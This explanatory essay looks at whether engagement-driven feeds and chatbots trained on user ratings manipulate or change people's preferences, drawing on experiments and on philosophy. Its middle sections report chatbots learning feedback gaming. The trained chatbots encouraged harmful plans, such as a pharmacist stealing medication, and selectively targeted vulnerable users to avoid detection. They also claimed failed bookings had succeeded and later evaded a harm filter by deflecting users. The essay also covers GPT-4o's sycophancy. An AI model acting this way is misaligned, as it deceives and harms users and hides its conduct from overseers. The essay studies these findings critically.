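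Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. Users who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who had used the algorithm for years before the experiment had presumably already followed such accounts, and they kept following them after switching it off.

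This could also explain why the Meta experiment found no effect, but it is an inference, because no participant in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also have differed from the other participants. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could explain it.

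X's own algorithm had no measurable effect on hostility between parties, but a different ranking can affect it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X for a week. The extension moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes either up or down, and this changed how participants felt about the opposing party. Milli and colleagues report that moving such posts down did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. This is evidence against the view that platforms need hostility to keep people engaged, at least over a week.

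### Why a few weeks can't settle a claim about years

Suppose a feed shifts its users' opinions by 0.01 SD a month. After seven weeks the shift is about 0.016 SD, which the X experiment was far too small to detect. If the drift continues at the same rate, it reaches 1.2 SD after ten years, which is a very large change. The drift may well slow or stop, because people forget arguments, hear other ones and get bored, but an experiment that lasts weeks can't show whether it does.

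Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a feed moved one user in a hundred by one standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would rise by 0.01 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have detected a small, highly susceptible group. They also point out that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 after criticism, so an earlier version may have had effects that their study did not reproduce.

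Comparing the two groups in these experiments also misses any effect that the feed has on users by changing what other people write. If angry posts reach more people, writers learn to produce angry posts, which also appear in chronological feeds, so both groups see them. Changing the feed for a few thousand users doesn't change the supply of these posts.

All of this limits what the null results rule out, but it doesn't make them evidence that feeds have large effects over years. The experiments also make it unlikely that a slanted set of recommendations could radicalise an ordinary viewer in an afternoon, because Liu and colleagues would probably have seen that effect.

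### Whether a strategy explains the changes

The X experiment shows that a real feed changed people's political opinions, but not that the algorithm promoted conservative activists because it had this effect. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so they were the kind of post that gets an immediate response. An algorithm that ignored later effects on users could have chosen them for that reason. A platform's owner may also prefer certain content, in which case the influence would come from a person's decision rather than from optimisation.

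The increase in engagement doesn't show whether the algorithm changed people's preferences either. People may have used X more because the algorithm found posts that suited their existing tastes, or because it had changed whom they followed and what they cared about. An outside researcher with a browser extension can't run the retraining test that would distinguish these explanations. X could at least check its own data for posts that lowered engagement at first and raised it later, as in the simulation.

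Russell's claim that feeds make people more predictable is also untested in these studies, since none of them made the comparison that zdgroff proposed.

The evidence on extremism is mixed. Milli and colleagues found that reading the posts Twitter's algorithm selected made people feel worse about their political opponents immediately afterwards, as Russell would expect. But the X experiment found no lasting effect on hostility between parties. It found a shift to the right, apparently concentrated among Republicans and independents, rather than a move towards both extremes.

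Russell is therefore right that feeds built around engagement can give people angrier and more partisan material than they say they want, and that a feed can change political opinions within weeks. The evidence doesn't establish that any deployed feed has learned to change its users in order to raise its score. It gives even less support to his suggestion that such algorithms caused a resurgence of fascism, since the clearest measured effect on opinion is 0.12 standard deviations, on one platform, among people who had previously opted out of its algorithm.

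## Evidence from chatbots trained on human approval

Outside researchers can't retrain a platform's feed, but they can train a chatbot, because developers have released many language models for anyone to download. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded chatbots only for the approval of simulated users and examined which behaviours the training reinforced.

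Developers have mostly relied on ratings from paid workers. Ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, cost nothing and let a company tailor a chatbot to its customers. They also make it possible for a model to exploit an individual user's weaknesses, because the user reveals a good deal about herself in the conversation she rates. A model rarely has any information about the paid worker who will judge its answer, so it can usually exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters.

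### Four settings and one training loop

The training repeated these steps:

1. The chatbot holds many short conversations with simulated users.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

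Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. The table lists the four settings and what the chatbot learned in each.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing, and rates encouragement highly | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
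| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking, can't see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | Claim that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and has a good experience if he does | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

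Before this training, the model was almost entirely harmless, apart from some cases in action advice and a tendency to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wondered about selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

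Williams and colleagues call this behaviour feedback gaming, or getting good ratings by misleading or manipulating the person who gives them. They were surprised that the chatbot learned it through such a simple method, since it tried new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. In the tractor example, random variation almost never produced the twenty videos in a row that the strategy needed. But a chatbot can learn flattery gradually, because a slightly more encouraging reply gets a slightly better rating.

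### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

Many people who talk to a chatbot about their drinking would rate honest advice above harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only the vulnerable users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Each conversation started with background notes about the user, like the memory that some chatbots keep. The notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

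Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everybody else appropriate advice. To see why, suppose that encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everybody would change the average rating by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88 points. Encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.06 points, a small gain that no policy that treats all users well can match.

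Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were vulnerable, replaced the word "gullible", which may have made these users too easy to identify, with an arbitrary difference. Vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than before. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, the chatbot used what people said later in the conversation, though it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

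Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The scores often hardly changed, even when all users in training had been vulnerable. The scores of the chatbot that targeted 2% of users did not differ from the original model's.

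### Why the remedies worked poorly

One remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. In therapy talk, this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had a separate language model judge the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The versions they tried included a judge with a written list of principles, a judge that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one whose rejected conversations served as bad examples. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. With the filter, the booking chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance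 by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users would eventually discover a missing ticket, but they might never suspect that the question about the weather served to hide an error.

A filter removes only the harmful conversations that the judge detects. Any it misses stay in the data with their high ratings, so training favours the kinds of harm that the judge can't detect. Filtering can also fail when the judge detects the worst cases. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge could identify the trained chatbot's harmful replies, but the chatbot had learned to produce them from borderline conversations that the same judge had classified as harmless.

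Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying to users. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, and often endorsed deceiving users for their own good. This looks like intent, one of the four elements used to define manipulation. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

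### The objection that the users were simulated

The researchers simulated the users by instructing a language model to play people who reward encouragement, so the weakness was built in. The experiments therefore show that training finds such a weakness, but not how many people have it. Williams and colleagues admit that some details are also unrealistic. The booking tool fails every time, and in the action-advice scenario the harmful choice reliably turns out well.

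They reply that they wanted to show that this behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. The result with 2% of users supports this reply, because the simulation needs to be realistic only for a small minority. It would be hard to argue that no such minority exists, and 2% of a service's 100 million users is two million people. The booking result doesn't need a vulnerable minority, since no user can see what the software is hiding. The reply is weaker for the action advice result, which depends on bad decisions having pleasant consequences soon enough to affect the rating.

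Repeating the experiment with real people would have meant training a chatbot to exploit some of them. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams's team expects users' ratings to be even easier to game.

The best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests that the training may have been responsible but doesn't show it, because such platforms offer companionship and may attract more vulnerable people.

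### Exploited weaknesses or changed preferences

Russell's argument is about systems that change what people want, but these chatbots mostly exploited desires people already had. The pharmacist wanted permission before the conversation began, and the chatbot learned to give it. Williams and colleagues therefore used the term "feedback gaming". They thought an older term, "feedback tampering", fit deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values.

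The other settings are less clear-cut. In one, a traveller wrongly believes that she has a ticket, and beliefs are part of her preference state. The action-advice setting comes closest to Russell's argument. The user starts out undecided, the chatbot's reply makes him more likely to try gambling, and his good experience then raises the ratings he gives later in the conversation. The change in the user is therefore a means to a higher score. But the conversation lasts only two turns, and the simulated user does not exist afterwards, so a new taste for gambling cannot persist.

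These results also weaken the idea that a short horizon protects people. A chatbot can learn to lie about a booking without any long-term plan, because the lie gets approval in the same conversation. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase much. They attribute this to the weakness of their method and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective.

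### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal of human approval to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

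OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Such feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

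This is an early assessment and not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the ratings. Still, the effect is in the direction the simulations would suggest, and here the ratings came from real people.

OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide whether to release a model tested for sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. Approval therefore influenced the outcome twice, first as a reward in training and then when the company chose which version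 to release. That choice resembles the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery if people tire of it or come to regret the advice. However, rewarding long-term satisfaction also rewards a chatbot for making people dependent on it, if dependent people say they are satisfied.

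### What agreeable chatbots do to people's judgement

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a common tendency. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, and the models sided with 51% of them. The forum may be harsher than most people's friends, but the models also affirmed 47% of the actions in a separate set of statements about deception, illegality and other harmful conduct.

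Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either tended to affirm them or didn't. The affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial ones do. Those who talked to it rated themselves 25% more in the right, or about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. It made no difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether participants thought a human had written it.

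Because these experiments compared two kinds of advice with each other, part of the gap may come from the less agreeable chatbot making people doubt themselves. That doubt would benefit someone who was in the wrong. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants rated the quality of the affirming chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Agreement lets people keep a good opinion of themselves without changing anything. Many also seem not to recognise it as flattery. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that people often described the flattering chatbots as fair and honest. A user who mistakes agreement for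 impartial judgement will give it a thumbs-up in good faith, and a developer can't easily tell that rating apart from one given to a good answer.

Steve Rathje and colleagues studied the psychological effects of sycophantic chatbots in three experiments. The chatbots made people more inclined to think themselves better than average, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. The first experiment compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots based on GPT-4o and examined how they affected the extremity of people's attitudes.

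The default behaviour of a popular chatbot may already be close to what people like best. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The unmodified model had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

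According to Lee, the experiment covered one conversation on one kind of problem and measured whether people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions. Lee also describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to reinforce users' beliefs just to please them cut replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. So developers can reduce sycophancy with little effort, but if Hall and Hart are right, users will like the result less.

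In all of these studies, people approve of the agreeable answer immediately because they enjoy hearing it. Making a user more convinced that she was right doesn't raise the rating, so that effect is probably a side effect. Over a longer period, the change in the user could start to affect the rating. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal topics for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. People normally preferred advice from close friends and family to advice from a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one. The shift appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks.

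The narrowing was associated with feeling understood by the chatbot, not with greater certainty about one's own views. The effect is modest (0.19 standard deviations), but it changes what people want in a way that would increase their use of a chatbot. A company that selected models for long-term use would therefore reward sycophancy both for pleasing users and for changing their preferences.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

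In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can gradually move people towards a view they reject. They built a chatbot service with ordinary features such as web search and voice, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

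One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

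| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. One reason is that people seldom discuss anything that leads naturally to basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but by the end 40% of the covert group had still not seen basic income mentioned.

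The rarity of covert arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. Even if the entire effect came from participants who met at least one covert argument, it would be only about 0.07 standard deviations among them. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings met more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, yet they were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

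The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, before it could fade. In a separate test on the same service, a chatbot that spoke well of social media shifted people's views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, about 0.22 standard deviations would remain, still more than six times the covert effect.

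Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up. This is evidence against the idea that small nudges must accumulate, although the surveys could not have detected a very slow drift. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on issues where people hold firmer opinions. They also note that a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just instructing it to be, or have it argue more forcefully and risk being noticed.

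In the experiment, researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's opinion on one policy. A chatbot trained on ratings has no such target. It learns whatever earns approval, which arguing with people is unlikely to do. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages from some of the covert conversations and generated new replies to them using the overt instruction. They then scored both sets of replies with a reward model, which predicts what users would prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, so training on approval would tend to discourage the kind of open argument that changed people's opinions most.

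Flattery also isn't limited by a shortage of openings. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, while a chatbot can agree with the user whenever she asks for advice or gives an opinion. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to feel that their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, whereas flattery made people more willing to come back.

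## Which preferences should count when a person's preferences change

People who spent three weeks talking to a sycophantic chatbot came to like a chatbot's advice a little more relative to advice from friends and family. Whether this harmed them depends on whose judgement counts. A participant might have objected at the start to becoming someone who takes her troubles to a chatbot, but be content with it three weeks later. It is hard to use her own preferences to judge whether the change was harmful, because they are what changed.

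*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or break an instruction she gave in anticipation of such a request. Ulysses gave his crew a similar instruction when he had them tie him to the mast, and most readers side with the earlier Ulysses because the later one would have steered towards the Sirens. It is harder to side with the earlier Alice, because the later one may be giving in to a craving or may have decided that the diet makes her miserable.

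So far the assistant has not changed Alice. But suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than urging her to eat well. She would end up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her satisfaction would be real, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

### Normative ambiguity

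Suppose health-minded Alice values a month of healthy meals at 5 and a month of fast food at −5, while relaxed Alice values them at 2 and 8. The assistant can either encourage her to eat well, which keeps her health-minded, or soothe her and order fast food, which makes her relaxed from the second month on. The table shows how each Alice would judge ten months of either policy.

| Who judges all ten months | Encourage | Soothe |
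|---|---|---|
| Health-minded Alice | 50 | −50 |
| Relaxed Alice | 20 | 80 |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous. In their model of changing preferences, a policy is best by the lights of a preference state θ if it maximises the expected value of

R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to the horizon H,

with the same θ in every term. Normative ambiguity means that no single policy is best in this sense for every preference state the person could reach. Alice's situation is therefore ambiguous even if the assistant never soothes her. Mere disagreement about numbers is not enough, though. If relaxed Alice valued fast food at only 1, she would still prefer healthy meals, and encouragement would be best for both.

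Learning more about Alice would not remove the ambiguity, because the example already assumes the assistant knows exactly what each Alice wants. Someone still has to decide how to combine their judgements.

### Four objectives

The table shows four ways of doing so. In each formula, Σ is a sum over all steps up to the horizon. The formulas differ only in the choice of θ.

| Objective | Formula | Reason for using it | Encourage | Soothe |
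|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | The person living through a moment should judge it | 50 | 67 |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | People often judge better in hindsight | 50 | 80 |
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | Changing people seems pointless if their later preferences don't count | 50 | −50 |
| Privileged reward, with health-minded Alice as the judge | Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | One preference state, θ*, is the correct one to judge by | 50 | −50 |

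Under real-time reward, soothing Alice loses 10 points in the first month and gains 3 in each later month, so it wins over any horizon of five months or more. Converting Bob to a conspiracy theory won for the same reason.

Carroll and colleagues add that real-time reward can favour one policy over another that every preference state ranks higher. Suppose a calm user rates careful answers at 2 and sensational ones at 1. One sensational answer leaves her excited for the rest of the session, and she then rates careful answers at 20 and sensational ones at 10. She prefers careful answers in both moods. But under real-time reward, ten careful answers earn 20 points, while one sensational answer followed by nine careful ones earns 1 + 9 × 20 = 181.

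Under final reward, the earlier person's preferences don't count. In Bob's case, converting him is the best policy even with a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob judges the result. Ordinary training on human ratings is somewhat similar, because a rater judges a chatbot's answer only after reading it, when it may already have flattered her.

Initial reward protects Alice in this example, but it fails in other cases. Privileged reward gives good results if the designers choose the right θ*, but choosing relaxed Alice's preferences would reverse the result. One candidate for θ* is what a person would prefer after informed reflection, but designers can't work that out without deciding which of the person's attitudes are mistakes.

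Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension, though he could pay £200, because he cares much less about his retired self than about his present one. An idealised version of him would want to pay more if this attitude is an error of reasoning, but might not if it is legitimate, since he would then still hold it. Researchers disagree about which it is, so a designer who idealises the worker's preferences has to decide between the two views.

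### Derek and the life of a poet

A system that optimises initial reward can still change a person's preferences. It has nothing to gain directly from changing preferences that don't count, which is why initial reward looks like the cautious choice. Carroll and colleagues show how this influence can arise with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he did become a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

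Suppose that ambitious Derek values each month as a poet at 10 and each month of his ordinary life at 0. Under initial reward, the assistant does best by making him a poet and keeping him one, which scores 240 over two years. Derek the poet values each month at −10, so he would value the same two years at −240. His unhappiness is a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted. The objective doesn't count it, so the assistant would behave the same way if the poet valued each month at −1,000.

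Under final reward, the best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then let him stop. He then regains his old ambition to be a poet and judges those years by it. Under real-time reward, which gave bad results for Alice and Bob, the best policy is to leave Derek alone.

One could defend the assistant because Derek accepted in advance that poetry might make him unhappy. People sometimes put achievement before happiness, and may be grateful to a friend who held them to that choice. But this defence is much weaker when the assistant keeps pushing him after he has given up the ambition.

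### Lock-in

Initial reward can also cause lock-in, in which a system keeps a person in a preference state they would otherwise have left. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what a user, Charlie, values while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and its developers then train it to satisfy those values over many conversations. The chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because he may report the ones the chatbot has kept in place.

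Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model lock-in across a whole society. Each user has values V, and her assistant has a model M of those values. Social conditions favour some values E, which change over time. For a single user, the equations are

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V),
dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Here w is how quickly the user adapts to new conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model of her. They call α "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures how strongly the assistant pulls her towards that model, which always lags behind her. If E moves at a steady speed v, she ends up behind it by a distance of

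(α + λ)v / (λw).

With the simulations' default values, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user trails by 20v if her assistant has no influence, by 40v if α is 0.1, and by 120v if α is 0.5. An assistant that learns faster does less harm. When α is 0.1, she trails by 24v instead of 40v if λ is raised to 0.5.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, very large change in conditions. Weakly influenced users soon recovered, while strongly influenced users stayed far behind. The strongly influenced users kept relying heavily on their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. In a version of the model where institutions follow people's values, this delay slows the institutions too.

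The results follow largely from the model's equations, in which an assistant can only pull a user towards her past, so a stronger pull must delay her more. The paper doesn't measure whether real assistants have this effect. The delay is also bad only if people should move towards E. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might do them good.

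### What philosophers say about changing preferences

Parfit gives a reason not to serve every past preference. He considers the theory that a person's interests consist in the fulfilment of her desires. If desires at all times counted equally, she should now try to fulfil some that she no longer has and never will again, which Parfit finds implausible. If he is right, and Alice has given up her diet for good, her past desire for it is a poor reason to refuse her request. But if she will want the diet again tomorrow, his point doesn't apply.

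He also gives an example that counts against relying on hindsight. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday and a drug made him forget it, or he will have one hour of painful surgery later today. Most people in his position would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, because it would be over, but almost anyone planning ahead would choose the one-hour operation. An assistant that scheduled surgery to satisfy the patient's preference this morning would have booked the ten-hour operation for yesterday.

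Hindsight is also unreliable because people adjust their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. They form without the person intending it, unlike preferences that someone deliberately cultivates. If a feed stopped offering long documentaries, its users might stop wanting them, and their contentment would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

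The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a problem for foresight as well. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what it is like, which they couldn't have known beforehand, and also changes what they value. Becoming a parent is the usual example. People can't fully judge what life as a parent would be like before they have a child, and afterwards they judge it with values that parenthood gave them.

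Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this idea to criticise a test for nudges that Sunstein had developed with the economist Richard Thaler. Nudges steer people towards an option without removing the others. A nudge passes the test if people would judge themselves better off after it, assuming they were thinking clearly and had all the relevant evidence. Pettigrew imagines that a government nudges him to adopt a child when he would prefer to stay childless. He would probably come to love the child and be glad of the nudge. The nudge would therefore pass the test, although it served an end he didn't have beforehand and gave him new ends by which to approve of it.

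Asking him both before and after the nudge would rule this case out, but Pettigrew argues that this test still fails, partly because it leaves out the preferences he would have developed without the nudge. He might slightly prefer adopting both before and after, yet have come to care far more about his childless life if he had stayed in it.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. The best choice then depends on a weighted average of those selves' judgements. Suppose a man deciding whether to adopt a child now values parenthood at 6 and childlessness at 8. If he adopted, he would come to value parenthood at 9, and if he didn't, he would still value childlessness at 8. With equal weights for his present and future selves, adopting scores 7.5 and staying childless scores 8. Adopting scores higher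 only if his future self gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

Pettigrew's theory is about a person's own choices, and it would be riskier as an objective for an optimiser. If a system could make the future parent value parenthood at 15 instead of 9, a weight of one-quarter would be enough to favour adopting. Maximising the average therefore rewards the system for creating selves who are easy to please, unless something else limits how it may create them. The weights may also change, and Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who reassesses them at each decision may end up with an inconsistent plan.

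These difficulties suggest considering how a person's preferences changed, as well as what they were before and after. Nora Ammann's *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* addresses this question and treats the malleability of values as a problem for AI alignment. Franklin and colleagues say that people have "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how their preferences form. They draw on an account of autonomy that objects to subliminal influence because it prevents a person from understanding why she wants what she wants. This account rules out manipulation and induced addiction, but allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character.

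### Education, therapy, addiction and advertising

The table compares four familiar changes by what the person thinks of them before and after, and by whether she understands how they happened.

| Change | Before | After | Does she understand the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A course teaches a pupil to enjoy poetry | Uninterested | Glad | Mostly |
| Therapy leads a patient to drop beliefs she had endorsed | Often reluctant | Usually glad | Mostly, if the therapist explains the method |
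| A betting app gets a user addicted | Opposed | Wants to bet, but may wish she didn't | Often |
| An advertisement makes a shopper want a watch | Indifferent | Pleased with the watch | Partly |

Education is a problem for any standard that lets a person's earlier preferences veto a change, because a pupil who dislikes poetry would veto learning to enjoy it. Approval afterwards is too weak a standard, since a school that indoctrinates its pupils may also produce grateful ones. The way the pupils' preferences changed helps to distinguish education from indoctrination. Pupils who hear the objections to what they are learning can reject it, and those who accept it can later explain why.

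Patients often have a meta-preference, a preference about their own preferences, that pupils lack. Someone who goes to therapy because she wants to stop thinking as she does has in a way agreed to the change, even if she resists it in a particular session. If Charlie had asked for that kind of help, this would justify a chatbot in challenging him, but not in making him dependent on it, even if he might later approve of that too.

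Addiction shows that understanding the cause of a preference is not enough to decide whether it should count. A smoker may know exactly why she craves a cigarette and still crave it. Parfit mentions the possible answer of giving less weight, or none, to desires that a person regrets having. This works for a smoker who wishes she could stop. But a contented addict does not regret her desire, so the case against the betting app must rest on her earlier objection or on how the app got her addicted.

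Judged by final reward, almost any advertisement that works would be acceptable, because the shopper likes her watch. How the advertisement influenced her again matters, but the difference is one of degree. An advertisement that states the watch's price and battery life gives her reasons she can check. An advertisement that shows the watch on a famous actor may make her want it without giving her any reason. Many advertisements do both, so a rule against influence without reasons would need a threshold.

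### When influence is the purpose of a system

Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. An objective that forbids all influence would prevent the benefit as well as the harm.

However, the paper shows how hard it is to permit only good influence. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudge. When she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and objects. Many people would approve of this nudge, or at least mind it much less than turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But the paper gives Diana exactly the same numbers as Bob, so any objective that uses only the numbers must recommend influencing both of them or neither.

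One could object that the numbers leave out too much, such as a long-standing wish by Diana to get fit. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could ever record everything relevant. Even with a fuller description, somebody has to decide that a wish to get fit counts for more than a wish to be left alone, and Diana may have had a good reason to rest. Designers who build a system to influence people for the better have therefore chosen what counts as better.

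Designers could leave more of the choice to users, for instance by letting Diana say in advance when she wants nudges. But her instruction can then conflict with what she wants later, as Alice's did. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so an earlier instruction shouldn't always take priority. A designer might let Alice cancel hers after a day's delay, so that she could act on a lasting change of mind but not on a passing craving. The designer would still choose how long she has to wait.

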